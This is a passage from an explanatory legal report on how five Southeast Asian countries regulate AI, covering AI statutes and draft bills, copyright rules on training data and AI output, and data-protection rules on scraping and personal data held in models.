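# How Southeast Asian states govern AI through existing law

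## What "existing law" means, and where the five countries stand

Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are five of the six largest economies in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental body. Their governments deal with most of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do through laws that parliaments wrote for other purposes. A publisher who finds her books in a model's training data turns to the copyright act. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated video complains to the police or the communications ministry under a law on electronic information or cybercrime. A borrower rejected by a bank's software may have a claim under a data-protection act, and the buyer of a faulty AI product can use consumer law.

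Southeast Asia relies less exclusively on existing law to govern AI now than it did at the start of 2024, when no country in the region had an act of parliament on AI. The first was Vietnam's AI Law, promulgated in December 2025, according to Kristina Fong's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* in Fulcrum. It has applied since 1 March 2026. Thailand's government has published a draft bill, Indonesia's government plans to draft an act once a presidential regulation is issued, and members of the Philippine Congress have filed several bills. Singapore has no general AI statute, and *How the Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Regulated in Southeast Asia* (2026), a survey of nine countries by the law firm Drew & Napier, lists no draft there. Outside the five countries, Malaysia is consulting on a bill.

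### The terms

An *AI statute* is an act of parliament written specifically to regulate AI across sectors. This definition excludes Thailand's laws on disclosing the use of AI in advertising. Drew & Napier's survey correctly counts them as AI-specific legislation, but they do not affect how a hospital diagnoses patients or a bank scores borrowers.

*Retrofitting* means applying, interpreting or amending a law made for another purpose so that it covers AI. *Soft law* is guidance or principles that set out what an authority expects but carry no legal penalty of their own. A typical example is the circular letter on AI ethics that Indonesia's communications ministry issued in 2023, which Gunadi, in *Building trust in the algorithm*, describes as general guidelines for businesses and operators of electronic systems. In the Thai chapter published alongside Gunadi's, Athistha Chitranukroh and Thammapas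 Chanpanich observe that Thai regulators expect firms to follow their AI guidelines even where these are not binding, because doing so helps firms comply with binding rules. Fulcrum's analysis finds that soft law is similarly layered over ordinary binding law across the region.

Several companies may handle an AI model before it affects anyone, so rules on AI need names for their roles. The *developer* trains the model. The *provider* places an AI system on the market and may also be the developer. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. For example, an American laboratory might train a language model, a Bangkok software company might use it to build a loan-scoring product sold under the company's own brand, and a Thai bank might use that product to assess applicants. The laboratory would be the developer, the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. Vietnam's AI Law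 also has a category for people like the applicants, "affected persons". ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance has developers, deployers and users but no providers. It defines a developer as an entity that "designs, codes or produces an AI system", so the software company would probably count as one.

Older laws place duties on publishers, sellers, data controllers or, in Indonesia, *electronic system operators*, meaning anyone who provides, manages or runs an electronic system for users. Much of the work of applying these laws to AI is deciding which company in the supply chain fits the legal category, and sometimes more than one does.

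A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Southeast Asian regulators have difficulty governing these models partly because the developers are often abroad. Noer and Putra (2026), in *Consolidation Without Completion*, point out that Indonesia relies heavily on AI tools and cloud services from foreign companies, which limits the reach of its national jurisdiction. For example, a rule can fully bind a bank in Jakarta but have little force over the developer of the model behind the bank's software.

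### Three ways to retrofit

The quickest way to bring AI under an existing law is for a regulator to announce how it interprets that law. The Philippine National Privacy Commission did this in an advisory opinion of 19 January 2024, which gave organisations general guidance on using AI to process personal information and needed no vote in Congress. But an interpretation can go only as far as the law's wording allows. Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law, for instance, covers an "electronic agent", which it defines as a device within an electronic system that acts on electronic information automatically and that a person operates. A lawyer can read that definition to include AI, but Gunadi finds it arguably inadequate because AI systems, unlike conventional programs, often act autonomously and adapt to context.

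Parliament can instead amend the law. Fulcrum reports that when Vietnam passed its AI Law, it also passed updated intellectual property and cybersecurity laws, with revisions that deal with AI-specific incidents. An amendment can settle a point that an interpretation leaves open to argument, though the legislature has to find time for it. Vietnam's example also shows that a country can retrofit existing laws and pass an AI statute at the same time.

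A supervisor that already holds a suitable power may not need to reinterpret the law or issue a new text. Early in 2026 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology used existing penal law, chiefly the Cybercrime Prevention Act, to order the takedown of Grok, xAI's AI tool, because people could use it to generate malicious material about real individuals without their consent. Nilo Divina and Jay-r Ipac, who recount the case in the Philippine chapter next to Gunadi's, write that the department lifted the order a few days later, after xAI committed to corrective measures. The case shows that an existing power can get a foreign developer to respond within days. It is much weaker evidence of what the act means for AI, because Divina and Ipac describe only a potential violation and the department lifted the order on the basis of a promise.

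### Four kinds of law and who enforces them

Copyright protects the owner of a creative work against copying without permission. Owners mostly enforce it by suing, so how the law applies to AI depends on someone bringing a case. Indonesia is trying to address AI in legislation before the courts do. According to Noer and Putra, the government is amending the Copyright Law to cover the use of protected works as training data and the status of works made with AI assistance.

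Data-protection law protects people's control over information about them, and a specialised authority normally enforces it. The Philippines has the National Privacy Commission, Singapore the Personal Data Protection Commission and Thailand the Personal Data Protection Committee. Indonesia has had a Personal Data Protection Law since 2022 but still had no authority to enforce it in early 2026. In late February, the government published a draft presidential regulation to create one, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026) described as pending presidential approval.

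Electronic-information law is a looser category that includes Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law, Thailand's Computer-Related Crime Act and the Philippine Cybercrime Prevention Act. These laws aim to maintain order and safety online by keeping systems working and transactions trustworthy, and by protecting people from fraud, defamation and obscene material. Communications ministries and the police enforce them. Their powers can include shutting off access to a service, so authorities tend to use these laws early when an AI product causes a public scandal.

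Consumer law protects buyers against unsafe goods and misleading claims. Consumer agencies enforce it, and buyers can also seek compensation. In most places it applies to AI only because companies sell AI, but Vietnam also requires operators of large digital platforms to periodically assess and report on their use of AI.

Other laws besides these four can apply to AI. In July 2025 Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, listed the criminal code as relevant, along with the electronic-information and data-protection laws (Indonesia Sentinel, 2025). Thai lawyers would add the Gender Equality Act, the Trade Competition Act and the constitution. The four also overlap. An advertisement that uses cloned footage of a singer to sell a fraudulent investment could raise questions under all of them, with a different body responsible for each. Gunadi considers this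 fragmentation one of Indonesia's main problems, because authorities may overlap, apply inconsistent standards and still leave gaps between them. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) make much the same complaint about Philippine agencies in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*

### Which instrument outranks which

An act of parliament ranks below only the constitution and can create offences, fines and new authorities. The executive issues lower-ranking instruments, such as decrees, presidential regulations and ministerial circulars. These fill in the details of an act or organise the government's own work, and they may not contradict an act. Guidelines rank lowest and are not binding by themselves.

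Vietnam now has AI rules at every level, from statute to technical standards. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15), and the government then issued Decree No. 142/2026 to implement it. A circular of 10 March 2026 establishes a national AI ethics framework, and the Ministry of Science and Technology has issued a series of non-binding technical standards.

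The word "decree" means different things in different countries. In Vietnam, it is the instrument the government uses to implement a law. In Thailand, a royal decree is prepared by the cabinet and signed by the king. Thailand's draft AI act would leave it to royal decrees to designate *high-risk systems*, which the law subjects to stricter duties because of the harm they could do, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). A hospital therefore cannot tell from the bill whether its diagnostic software would count as high-risk. In English-language writing on Indonesia, a "decree" may be only a decision by ministers. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), for example, mentions a joint decree in which seven ministries set guidelines for the use of AI.

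The rank of a legal instrument currently matters most in Indonesia, where the government has chosen to begin with a presidential regulation (*peraturan presiden*, or *perpres*). This ranks below an act and below the government regulations that implement acts. Gunadi expects the AI regulation to make sectoral authorities align their own AI rules with it, which would be a real gain in a fragmented system. But it cannot create a criminal offence, because at the national level only an act of parliament can do so under Indonesian law. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive instruments alone are not enough for a technology of such consequence.

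High rank has its own weakness, though, because an act without its lower instruments can leave people with rights but no office to complain to. An act has required Indonesia to have a data-protection authority since 2022, but in early 2026 an unsigned presidential regulation was still holding it up.

### The position in December 2026

Vietnam is the simplest case because its AI Law is in force, with obligations that phase in over four years. Drew & Napier's survey gives the starting date as 1 January 2026, but the Vietnam chapter in Gunadi's collection gives 1 March, and Fulcrum also gives March.

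Indonesia's presidential regulation on AI has been almost ready for months. Nezar Patria announced the plan in July 2025. Kuniawan (2026) reported on 27 February 2026 that the text on AI ethics was 90 percent complete and awaiting the president's signature. In June the minister, Meutya Hafid, stressed that the country urgently needed AI-specific rules, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). The ministry announced on 27 July that drafting was complete, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*. The next day the draft was again with the president, according to Nezar. MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reported him as saying that the ministries had finished their review and that a comprehensive AI law would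 follow the regulation.

Yet on 20 October, Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) still reported that Indonesia was preparing its ethics rules and roadmap. On 12 November, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing more regulation, this time against attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The article did not make clear whether this belongs to the same text. The number of regulations is also uncertain. Noer and Putra describe two, one for the roadmap and one for ethics, while the ministry's statements in July referred to a single regulation on both. Noer and Putra expected enactment by the end of 2026 if the ministries stayed in agreement. That date deserves some caution because the rules had already been "awaiting signature" for many months.

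Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency released its draft act in July 2026, on 2 July according to Tilleke & Gibbins' notice and on 9 July according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The public hearing closed on 14 August, and the agency began processing the responses that day, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Two earlier drafts went to public hearing in 2022 and 2023, and a set of draft principles followed in 2025. Fulcrum attributes the two-year gap before the principles to the agency's view that a text modelled on the European Union's AI Act had to be refined for Thai circumstances.

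For the Philippines, Drew & Napier list several AI bills pending in Congress but no AI statute. Their Philippine entry is older than the others in the survey, so the one bill they name, on AI and automation in the labour industry, is best read as an example of what legislators have proposed. Tupaz and colleagues, writing at the end of June 2026, thought the country was moving towards binding rules through scattered efforts. Some agencies have acted before Congress. The Department of Education, for example, already requires schools to register an AI system with it before they use it.

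Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, together with general and sectoral law. The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu calls this mix the adjacent-law model. The frameworks have kept pace with the technology better than most statutes could. The second edition of the general framework came out in January 2020, followed by a framework for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. The framework for agents had its first update by June.

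| Country | General AI statute? | Latest known step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes | AI Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Fulcrum |
| Indonesia | No | Presidential rules on AI ethics and the roadmap still in preparation on 20 October 2026; an act to follow | Liputan6; MLex |
| Thailand | No, draft bill | Public hearing closed on 14 August 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Philippines | No | Several bills in Congress; efforts scattered across agencies in June 2026 | Drew & Napier; Tupaz and colleagues |
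| Singapore | No | Voluntary framework for AI agents updated in June 2026 | Drew & Napier |

New AI rules signed in Indonesia or passed in Thailand would change this table, but the older laws would still apply. Nezar said that Indonesia's future AI act would have to fit with the data-protection law, the electronic-information law and a planned cybersecurity law. In Vietnam, where the AI statute already applies, a company that uses AI may still have separate duties under the rules on personal data, consumer protection, banking, e-commerce and intellectual property.

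## Copyright: training on protected works and ownership of AI output

AI raises two copyright issues: whether developers may copy works to train models, and who, if anyone, owns the output. Singapore and Vietnam have provisions that permit much of this copying. The Philippines and Thailand rely on general exceptions that predate generative AI, and Indonesia's parliament is debating a bill that would make companies pay for training on news.

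### How training involves copying

Training begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves their articles or images on the developer's servers. Each saved file is a new copy, so this step engages the copyright owner's most basic right, which is to control copying. Article 9 of Indonesia's 2014 Copyright Law, for instance, reserves copying in any form to the owner and bars commercial copying without permission, according to *Kecerdasan Buatan, Ekonomi Kreatif dan Kaitannya dengan Hukum Indonesia* from JDIH Kabupaten Tegal, a regency's legal documentation office.

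The developer then stores the files, removes duplicates and cleans them, which usually creates more copies. Software also splits each work into tokens, small units such as syllables or pixels that a computer can represent as numbers. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) suggests that copyright may not cover the resulting version. That is debatable, because software can usually turn text tokens back into the original text.

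During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment in the model's parameters, the numbers that encode the patterns in its data, according to a California Assembly analysis. Meanwhile, the computer holds pieces of each work in memory. Indonesian and Philippine law both define reproduction to include temporary copies, so even this brief storage may require permission or a legal exception.

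It is harder to say whether the finished model contains a copy. Models do not keep their training texts as files, but they sometimes memorise passages and can repeat them. Two European courts reached different results in November 2025, though neither ruling binds courts in Southeast Asia. The High Court in London held at first instance that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was reproduction.

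Copying can also occur at the last step, when the model produces output. A chatbot that gives a user most of a newspaper article has made another copy of it, but one that reports the same facts in new words normally has not, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the underlying facts or ideas. Since collecting data and producing output can each involve copying, a developer can infringe copyright during collection even if the model never repeats a protected sentence, and permission to train does not by itself excuse reproducing articles on request.

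### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

A *text and data mining exception* lets people copy works for computational analysis without the owner's consent. Singapore's is in sections 243 and 244 of its Copyright Act 2021. Section 243 defines "computational data analysis" to include using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information. The Act's illustration of the second use is training a program to recognise images. The minister who introduced the bill told Parliament that the exception would cover AI training and commercial uses.

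Section 244 attaches five conditions to the copying:

1. The developer makes the copy for computational data analysis or to prepare the work for it.
2. The developer does not use the copy for any other purpose.
3. The developer does not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify the results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis.
4. The developer has lawful access to the material.
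5. The source is not itself an infringing copy, subject to some exceptions, including one for developers who did not know.

Most of the control publishers still have comes from the requirement that developers have lawful access to a work. A developer who gets around a paywall does not have lawful access. The Act gives breaching a database's terms of use as another example of unlawful access, but the Singapore Academy of Law doubts that this example works. A breach of contract is a private wrong and not normally "unlawful", and under Singapore case law an illustration cannot widen the provision it illustrates. The academy recommends an amendment stating that access in breach of contract is not lawful access.

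Section 187 voids any contract term that directly or indirectly excludes or restricts the exception. A newspaper may forbid subscribers to enter non-public parts of its website, because that term regulates access, but it may not limit their copying of articles to non-commercial analysis, because that restricts a use the Act permits.

The same reasoning weakens the usual way of refusing crawlers. Many websites use a robots.txt file to ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the academy concludes that the file is not an access control under the Act. It considers whether Parliament should give such files legal force, as the European Union does for machine-readable refusals, but points out that the same refusal would probably be void in a contract. A Singapore publisher who wants everyone to read an article for free, but no one to train on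 it, therefore has no reliable legal tool and in practice must either put up a paywall or accept the copying.

The minister justified the exception by arguing that computational analysis uses works as data points and not for their expression, so it does not hurt owners' commercial interests. The academy finds nothing in the text of section 243 that limits the exception to non-expressive uses. A language model learns from word choice and word order, which are how an author expresses ideas. The academy's reading makes the exception more useful to developers but removes much of the reassurance the minister gave authors.

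A developer who breaks one of the conditions loses the protection of section 244 but does not automatically infringe copyright. The copyright owner still has to show that the developer did something in Singapore that only the owner may do. The developer could also rely on fair use, which Legal Wires notes is a separate permitted use under the Act.

### Vietnam's permission and its limit

Before Vietnam last amended its Law on Intellectual Property, it had no comparable exception, and companies that trained AI on protected works risked civil, administrative and criminal liability, according to Mondaq. The National Assembly passed the amendment, Law No. 131/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. Viet Law's *Vietnam IP Law 2025 Update* gives its effective date as 1 April 2026, a month after Vietnam's AI Law took effect.

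Vietnam's amendment to its IP law adds a fifth clause to Article 7. In the translation by Tilleke & Gibbins, it permits organisations and individuals to use texts and data relating to intellectual property for scientific research, experimentation and training AI systems. The material must have been lawfully published, and the public must be allowed to access it. The use must also "not unreasonably affect the legitimate rights and interests" of authors and other owners. Developers don't have to ask permission or pay, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised IP law, retains controversial AI provision* (2025).

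Singapore's conditions mostly concern how the developer got the original and what it does with the copy. Vietnam's limit concerns the effect on the owner, which is much harder to judge in advance. If a newspaper sells training licences, it loses a sale whenever a developer trains without one. If a court counted this as unreasonable harm, little of the permission would remain for works that have a licensing market, but ignoring it would leave the limit with little force. Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam IP law change fuels debate, uncertainty over AI training data*, reported that both the creative and the technology industries were asking for clarity and that lawmakers had left key questions to an implementing decree. Hugh Stephens, a copyright commentator who generally takes the owners' side, thought the direction sensible but also expected the regulations to decide how it works (*Vietnam's New IP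 Law*, 2026).

### General exceptions in the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia

The Philippines has a flexible exception modelled on American law. Section 185 of its Intellectual Property Code permits fair use for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching, research and "similar purposes". A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the work's market or value.

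Some of these factors weigh against training on a news archive. The developer copies whole articles for commercial gain, and the model may answer questions that would otherwise have sent readers to the newspaper. The developer's best argument is that it uses the articles for a new purpose, to learn patterns rather than republish them. Philippine courts often look to American fair use decisions, though they do not have to follow them, and two decisions from the same week in 2025 could support either side. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California accepted the argument about purpose for training but not for keeping a library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for the developer on the evidence before him but warned that training without permission would often be illegal because of its effect on the market.

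Section 32 of Thailand's Copyright Act of 1994 excuses an act that does not conflict with the owner's normal exploitation of the work and does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate rights. These two conditions come from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Section 32 also lists uses that qualify if they meet the conditions, including non-profit research or study. A university training a model could make a reasonable case that its use is non-profit research, but a company selling a model could not easily do so and would have to argue that the two conditions are enough by themselves. Section 32/2 excuses copies that a computer needs to make to function normally, which may help with copies in working memory but is hard to apply to a permanent training archive.

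Indonesia's 2014 copyright law is the least accommodating to AI training. Article 44 permits uses such as education and research if the user credits the source in full and does not harm the creator's reasonable interests. Crediting every source is impractical when training a model on millions of documents. Article 43 also lets people take current news from newspapers and broadcasters as long as they credit the source. That helps explain why Indonesian press groups want the law to recognise journalism more clearly as protected work.

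### Indonesia's pending revision

An early version of the Indonesian bill, the House of Representatives' (DPR) *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia tentang Hak Cipta*, would have replaced the 2014 law entirely. It defined fair use in terms of education, research, criticism, news reporting, parody or "other non-commercial purposes", which would have left commercial developers little room to claim fair use.

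Indonesia's House announced in July 2026 that it had completed a draft copyright bill. *Indonesia’s AI copyright push opens new front in war over digital content* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that the bill would require technology platforms to pay for aggregating, republishing or previewing news and for using it to train AI. Collective management organisations, which collect royalties on behalf of many owners, would receive the money under state supervision and distribute it to publishers. A Chinese summary of the draft, *印尼AI版权法大修 谷歌等平台或需支付补偿* (中财网, 2026), adds that training on protected works in general would have to qualify as fair use or be licensed. *Indonesia’s new copyright bill would force Google and Meta to pay* (Deck, 2026) reports that companies that do not comply could lose their local business permits.

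The draft would also forbid people to use AI to copy an individual's "distinctive style". This would depart from ordinary copyright, which lets a painter imitate another's brushwork as long as she does not copy a particular picture. Courts would have to decide when a style belongs to one person rather than to a genre.

Much of the detail is still missing. Technical regulations are to settle how royalties are collected (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Aturan Royalti Karya Jurnalistik Masuk RUU, Baleg DPR*). Journalists have reasons both to welcome the bill and to worry about it. In June, Indra (2026) reported in *Copyright Law amendment threatens press freedom* that several of the bill's articles might lead to the prosecution of journalists and content creators who criticise public officials.

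A working committee of the House took up the bill in October (Aljannah, *Baleg DPR RI Bentuk Panja Pembahasan RUU Hak Cipta*), and Google, Meta and TikTok testified against parts of it on 11 November. By early December the leaders of the legislation committee thought it would probably pass in 2027 (Pramesi, 2026, *Bertemu LMC, Pimpinan Baleg DPR*). Vietnam's amendment and Singapore's 2021 exception, which the government introduced with AI training in mind, already bring AI into copyright law, although news coverage has described Indonesia as potentially the first Southeast Asian country to do so. Indonesia would be unusual for requiring payment.

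Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy communications minister, proposed on 2 December to review Presidential Regulation No. 32 of 2024, which concerns publishers' rights against digital platforms, alongside the copyright revision (Santosa, 2026, *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI*). The Ministry of Creative Economy is also drafting AI guidelines for 21 creative subsectors, which it plans to implement once the presidential rules on AI ethics and the national roadmap are issued (Antara News, 2026, *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors*). Such guidelines could help film studios use AI responsibly, but they could not give a developer permission to copy a film or take away the owner's right to sue.

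### Who owns AI output

None of the five countries gives an AI system copyright in its own work. The practical difficulty is deciding how much a person has to contribute for the output to be protected.

Vietnam's amended law excludes from copyright protection works that AI generates autonomously "without substantive human creative input", in Stephens' summary. Indonesia's 2014 law already defines an author as one or more people who produce something distinctive and personal. The law minister, Supratman Andi Agtas, said in October 2026 that works made entirely by AI cannot have copyright and that the government would put the limits into the bill, according to Metro TV's *Menkum Sebut Karya 100% Hasil AI Tidak Dapat Hak Cipta* (2026). The July draft would protect AI-assisted works that meet criteria for human involvement but does not specify how much involvement is enough. It would also require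 transparency, as Conventus Law notes.

The other three countries reach a similar result through older rules. The Philippine code defines an author as a natural person. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in a 2011 dispute over horse-racing tables that an original literary work needs a human author. Thailand's act protects a person who creates a work on their own initiative, and protection generally depends on facts such as the author's nationality or residence, which a program does not have.

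Someone who types one sentence into an image generator and publishes the result is unlikely to own the copyright in any of the five states. Someone who selects, rearranges and repaints parts of several generated images has a better claim, but perhaps only to the parts they added. Singapore protects sound recordings separately from compositions, and a company may be able to own a recording that has no individual author, even if no one owns the AI-generated tune.

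These rules give owners a reason to hide their use of AI, because those who admit it may lose the right to stop copying. Indonesia's draft tries to counter this by requiring disclosure. TikTok's Noudhy Valdryno told Indonesian lawmakers that the duty should not apply when AI is only a supporting tool, according to C-Level Folha's *Meta e TikTok se unem ao Google contra mudanças na lei* (2026). The objection is partly reasonable, since spelling correction and photo editing now routinely use AI. But an exemption for "supporting" uses would need its own threshold, and the draft has not yet set one for authorship.

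### One news archive in five countries

Suppose a foreign developer without a licence wants to train a model on twenty years of articles from a national newspaper, all free to read online. Its local office downloads the archive to a server in the country. The developer then sends a copy to a data centre abroad, trains the model there and sells subscriptions to readers in the newspaper's home market. The table applies each country's current law to the local download.

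| Country | Is the local copy lawful? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Probably, if the developer meets the conditions of section 244 | Sending the archive to a separate company for training may be a forbidden supply |
| Vietnam | Probably, because the articles are published and open to the public | A finding that the training unreasonably harms the newspaper |
| Philippines | Uncertain | How a court weighs the new purpose against commercial gain and harm to the market |
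| Thailand | Doubtful, because the developer is seeking profit | A court accepting the two general conditions of section 32 as enough |
| Indonesia | Probably not | Passage of the bill, which would require payment for training on news |

The outcome in the Singapore row depends on how the developer has organised its business. If the local office and the data centre belong to one company, the archive may never go to another "person". If they are separate companies, the developer would have to present the transfer as collaborative research. The Singapore Academy of Law considers it unclear whether the law permits outsourced analysis and recommends an amendment to permit it.

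Now suppose the developer runs the crawler from the overseas data centre and saves the copies abroad, but takes the same articles, trains the same model and has the same customers. Copyright is territorial, so infringement under Singapore's act requires someone to do or authorise a protected act in Singapore. The academy concludes that the exception has the same territorial limit, so a developer sued elsewhere probably could not rely on section 244. The other four countries' laws also generally apply only to copying within their own borders. The newspaper would therefore have to rely on the law of the country where the data centre is located. In the United States, a judge would apply American fair use, while in Japan the developer could invoke a broad exception for data analysis.

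The newspaper has some rights abroad, because more than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention and protect works from other members. But suing overseas is expensive, and the newspaper must first find out where the copying happened, which the developer may never have disclosed.

Domestic copyright law covers selling the model at home only if the product contains a copy of the newspaper's articles. On the Munich court's reasoning, a downloadable model that has memorised articles might count as a copy, but on the London court's reasoning, a model that stores no articles would not. When customers use the model over the internet, its parameters never enter the country, so the newspaper's clearest local claim would be that the chatbot reproduced its articles in answers to local users.

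Moving a server could therefore change an Indonesian newspaper's case entirely. The Indonesian bill could avoid this problem because a duty to pay, backed by a threat to local business permits, need not depend on where a company keeps its servers. It would put pressure on Google or Meta, which have large businesses in Indonesia, but less on a developer with no permit to lose.

### The arguments over payment

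Rights holders argue that developers take the value of their work and then compete with it. Indonesia's Press Council said in June 2026 that AI companies had never paid for journalistic works (CNN Indonesia, *Dewan Pers Ungkap Perusahaan AI Tak Pernah Bayar Karya Jurnalistik*, 2026). Press groups want stronger protection for the economic rights of publishers and journalists (Indra, *Press groups defend copyright proposal after Google pushback*, 2026). Stephens objects that Singapore's section 187 weakens owners' bargaining power because, in practice, it prevents them from using contracts to stop AI developers from taking their content (*Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*).

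Defenders of Singapore's approach can reply that copyright owners still control access through paid subscriptions and can sue if a model reproduces their work. These protections suit a financial database, but they are little help to a local news site that needs free readers to attract advertising. They also don't help an author whose book has already been copied lawfully, since one lawful copy is enough to train on.

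Developers respond that they cannot negotiate with the owner of every page on the web and that strict rules would drive development elsewhere. Google has warned that overly rigid rules in Indonesia could hold back innovation and investment. At the November hearing, TikTok argued that platforms cannot reliably tell who owns a work or what licences exist. Collective management would reduce the number of negotiations, because a developer could make one payment to a collecting body instead of thousands to individual owners. The collecting body would still have to decide how much each publisher's articles had contributed to a model.

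Not all software companies support broad exceptions. SIIA (2024), an American industry association, told Singapore's government that AI had grown while copyright owners were free to license their content. It called restrictions on that freedom ill-advised and opposed further exemptions that would let users bypass access controls. Its evidence shows that licensing and AI growth can coexist, but it doesn't show that small developers could afford the licences.

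The Indonesian debate mixes AI training with linking to news. Meta's Berni Moestafa told lawmakers that pointing readers to an article is different from republishing it, and that payment for links could cost publishers readers, advertising and subscriptions. This concern has a precedent in Canada, where Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram when the country required platforms to pay for news links in 2023. But the argument supports free links much better than free training, because a link can bring a newspaper readers, while a model trained on its archive may answer their questions without sending them to the site. The House could drop the charge for links and keep the one for training.

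### What copyright leaves untouched

Copyright covers the works used to train a model and output that imitates them, so a government would learn very little about whether a model is dangerous, even from a perfect system for paying rights holders. A developer could license every textbook it used and still produce a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's network. Another could train a harmless story generator on pirated novels and face a copyright problem that the first developer avoided.

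The gap exists because copyright protects the wording of a work, not the facts or methods in it. The owner of a chemistry book can object if a model repeats its sentences, but not if the model explains in new words how to make a poison, because such instructions are largely facts and methods. Owners can also settle or sell a licence without considering how the model might affect other people. A news archive may contain details about those people too, and their rights come from data-protection law.

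## Data protection: personal data in training and automated decisions

Each of the five countries has a general data-protection statute: Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012, the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012, Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019, Indonesia's Law No. 27 of 2022 and Vietnam's Law on Personal Data Protection, in force since 1 January 2026. These laws protect the people who appear in a newspaper's archive, such as defendants, accident victims and candidates for village office.

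Four of the five data protection laws predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They apply to personal data regardless of the technology used, so regulators have extended them to AI mostly by publishing guidance. The main duties fall on the *data controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A *data processor* handles data on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

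### What makes data personal

Information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified, either from the information alone or by combining it with other information. For example, "A dentist earns 90,000 baht a month" is not personal data on its own, but it becomes personal data if it specifies a district that has only one dentist, even if the dentist is not named. Singapore's definition also covers data "whether true or not", which matters now that chatbots generate false statements about real people.

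Personal information on the open web still counts as personal data, but the countries disagree on how freely a developer may scrape it. Singapore is permissive. Its Personal Data Protection Commission published guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) summarises. A developer may scrape personal data from an unrestricted page without consent. If the data is behind a paywall or login, the developer must first assess whether it still counts as publicly available, considering the barrier's purpose, how hard it is to pass and whether the same data is open elsewhere. If this is arguable, the developer must record its reasoning and show it to the commission on request.

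Under the guidelines, those who don't want their data scraped should put up digital barriers. This is sensible advice for a company with a staff directory, but it does little for a person named in a news report, who has no control over the newspaper's website.

Under the Philippine National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on Data Scraping of Publicly Available Personal Data* (2026), public availability does not amount to consent for uses that people could not reasonably have expected. A scraper needs a specific purpose and a lawful basis, must tell people about the scraping beforehand or at the next practical opportunity, and must assess the privacy risks. Scraping is unauthorised if it breaches a website's terms or bypasses technical measures against it, and a footnote lists robots.txt among those measures. A robots.txt file can therefore help make scraping unlawful in the Philippines when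 the pages contain personal data, although it gives publishers in Singapore no reliable protection under copyright law.

The Philippine advisory also requires companies that buy scraped data to verify that the seller scraped it lawfully. Any further processing of data from unauthorised scraping is itself unauthorised, so a Manila company that fine-tunes a model on a purchased dataset cannot avoid responsibility simply by blaming the vendor.

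A photograph in which friends could recognise someone is personal data, but stricter rules usually apply once software converts the face into a template, a set of measurements that can identify the person. Thailand's act treats face-recognition, iris and fingerprint data as sensitive and normally requires explicit consent. A company could argue that it makes no templates when it trains an image generator on holiday photos, but not when it trains a face-recognition system on them.

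Data protection law is hardest to apply to personal data that remains only inside a model. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, until it reproduced parts of its training data, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

European regulators have disagreed over whether a model trained on personal data holds that data. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model as such does not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board decided later that year that the answer varies by model, and that developers can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The board's test fits the Southeast Asian statutes better, because they also depend on whether someone can be identified. In its guidelines, Singapore expects organisations to adopt techniques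 for removing inaccurate personal data from models as those techniques mature, which also suggests that a model can hold personal data.

### Finding a legal basis for training

Consent is the most familiar ground for using personal data, but a developer cannot ask everyone named on the web for it. Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines also recognise *legitimate interests* as a ground. An organisation relying on it must have a genuine purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Article 20 of the Indonesian law lists legitimate interests among several alternatives to consent, although Drew & Napier's guide stresses Indonesia's requirement of prior written consent.

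A developer could plausibly argue that a language model needs a wide range of text and that the names in it are incidental. The developer would struggle to defend scraping a forum for HIV patients this way, because health data is sensitive and the legal alternatives to consent for using it are much narrower.
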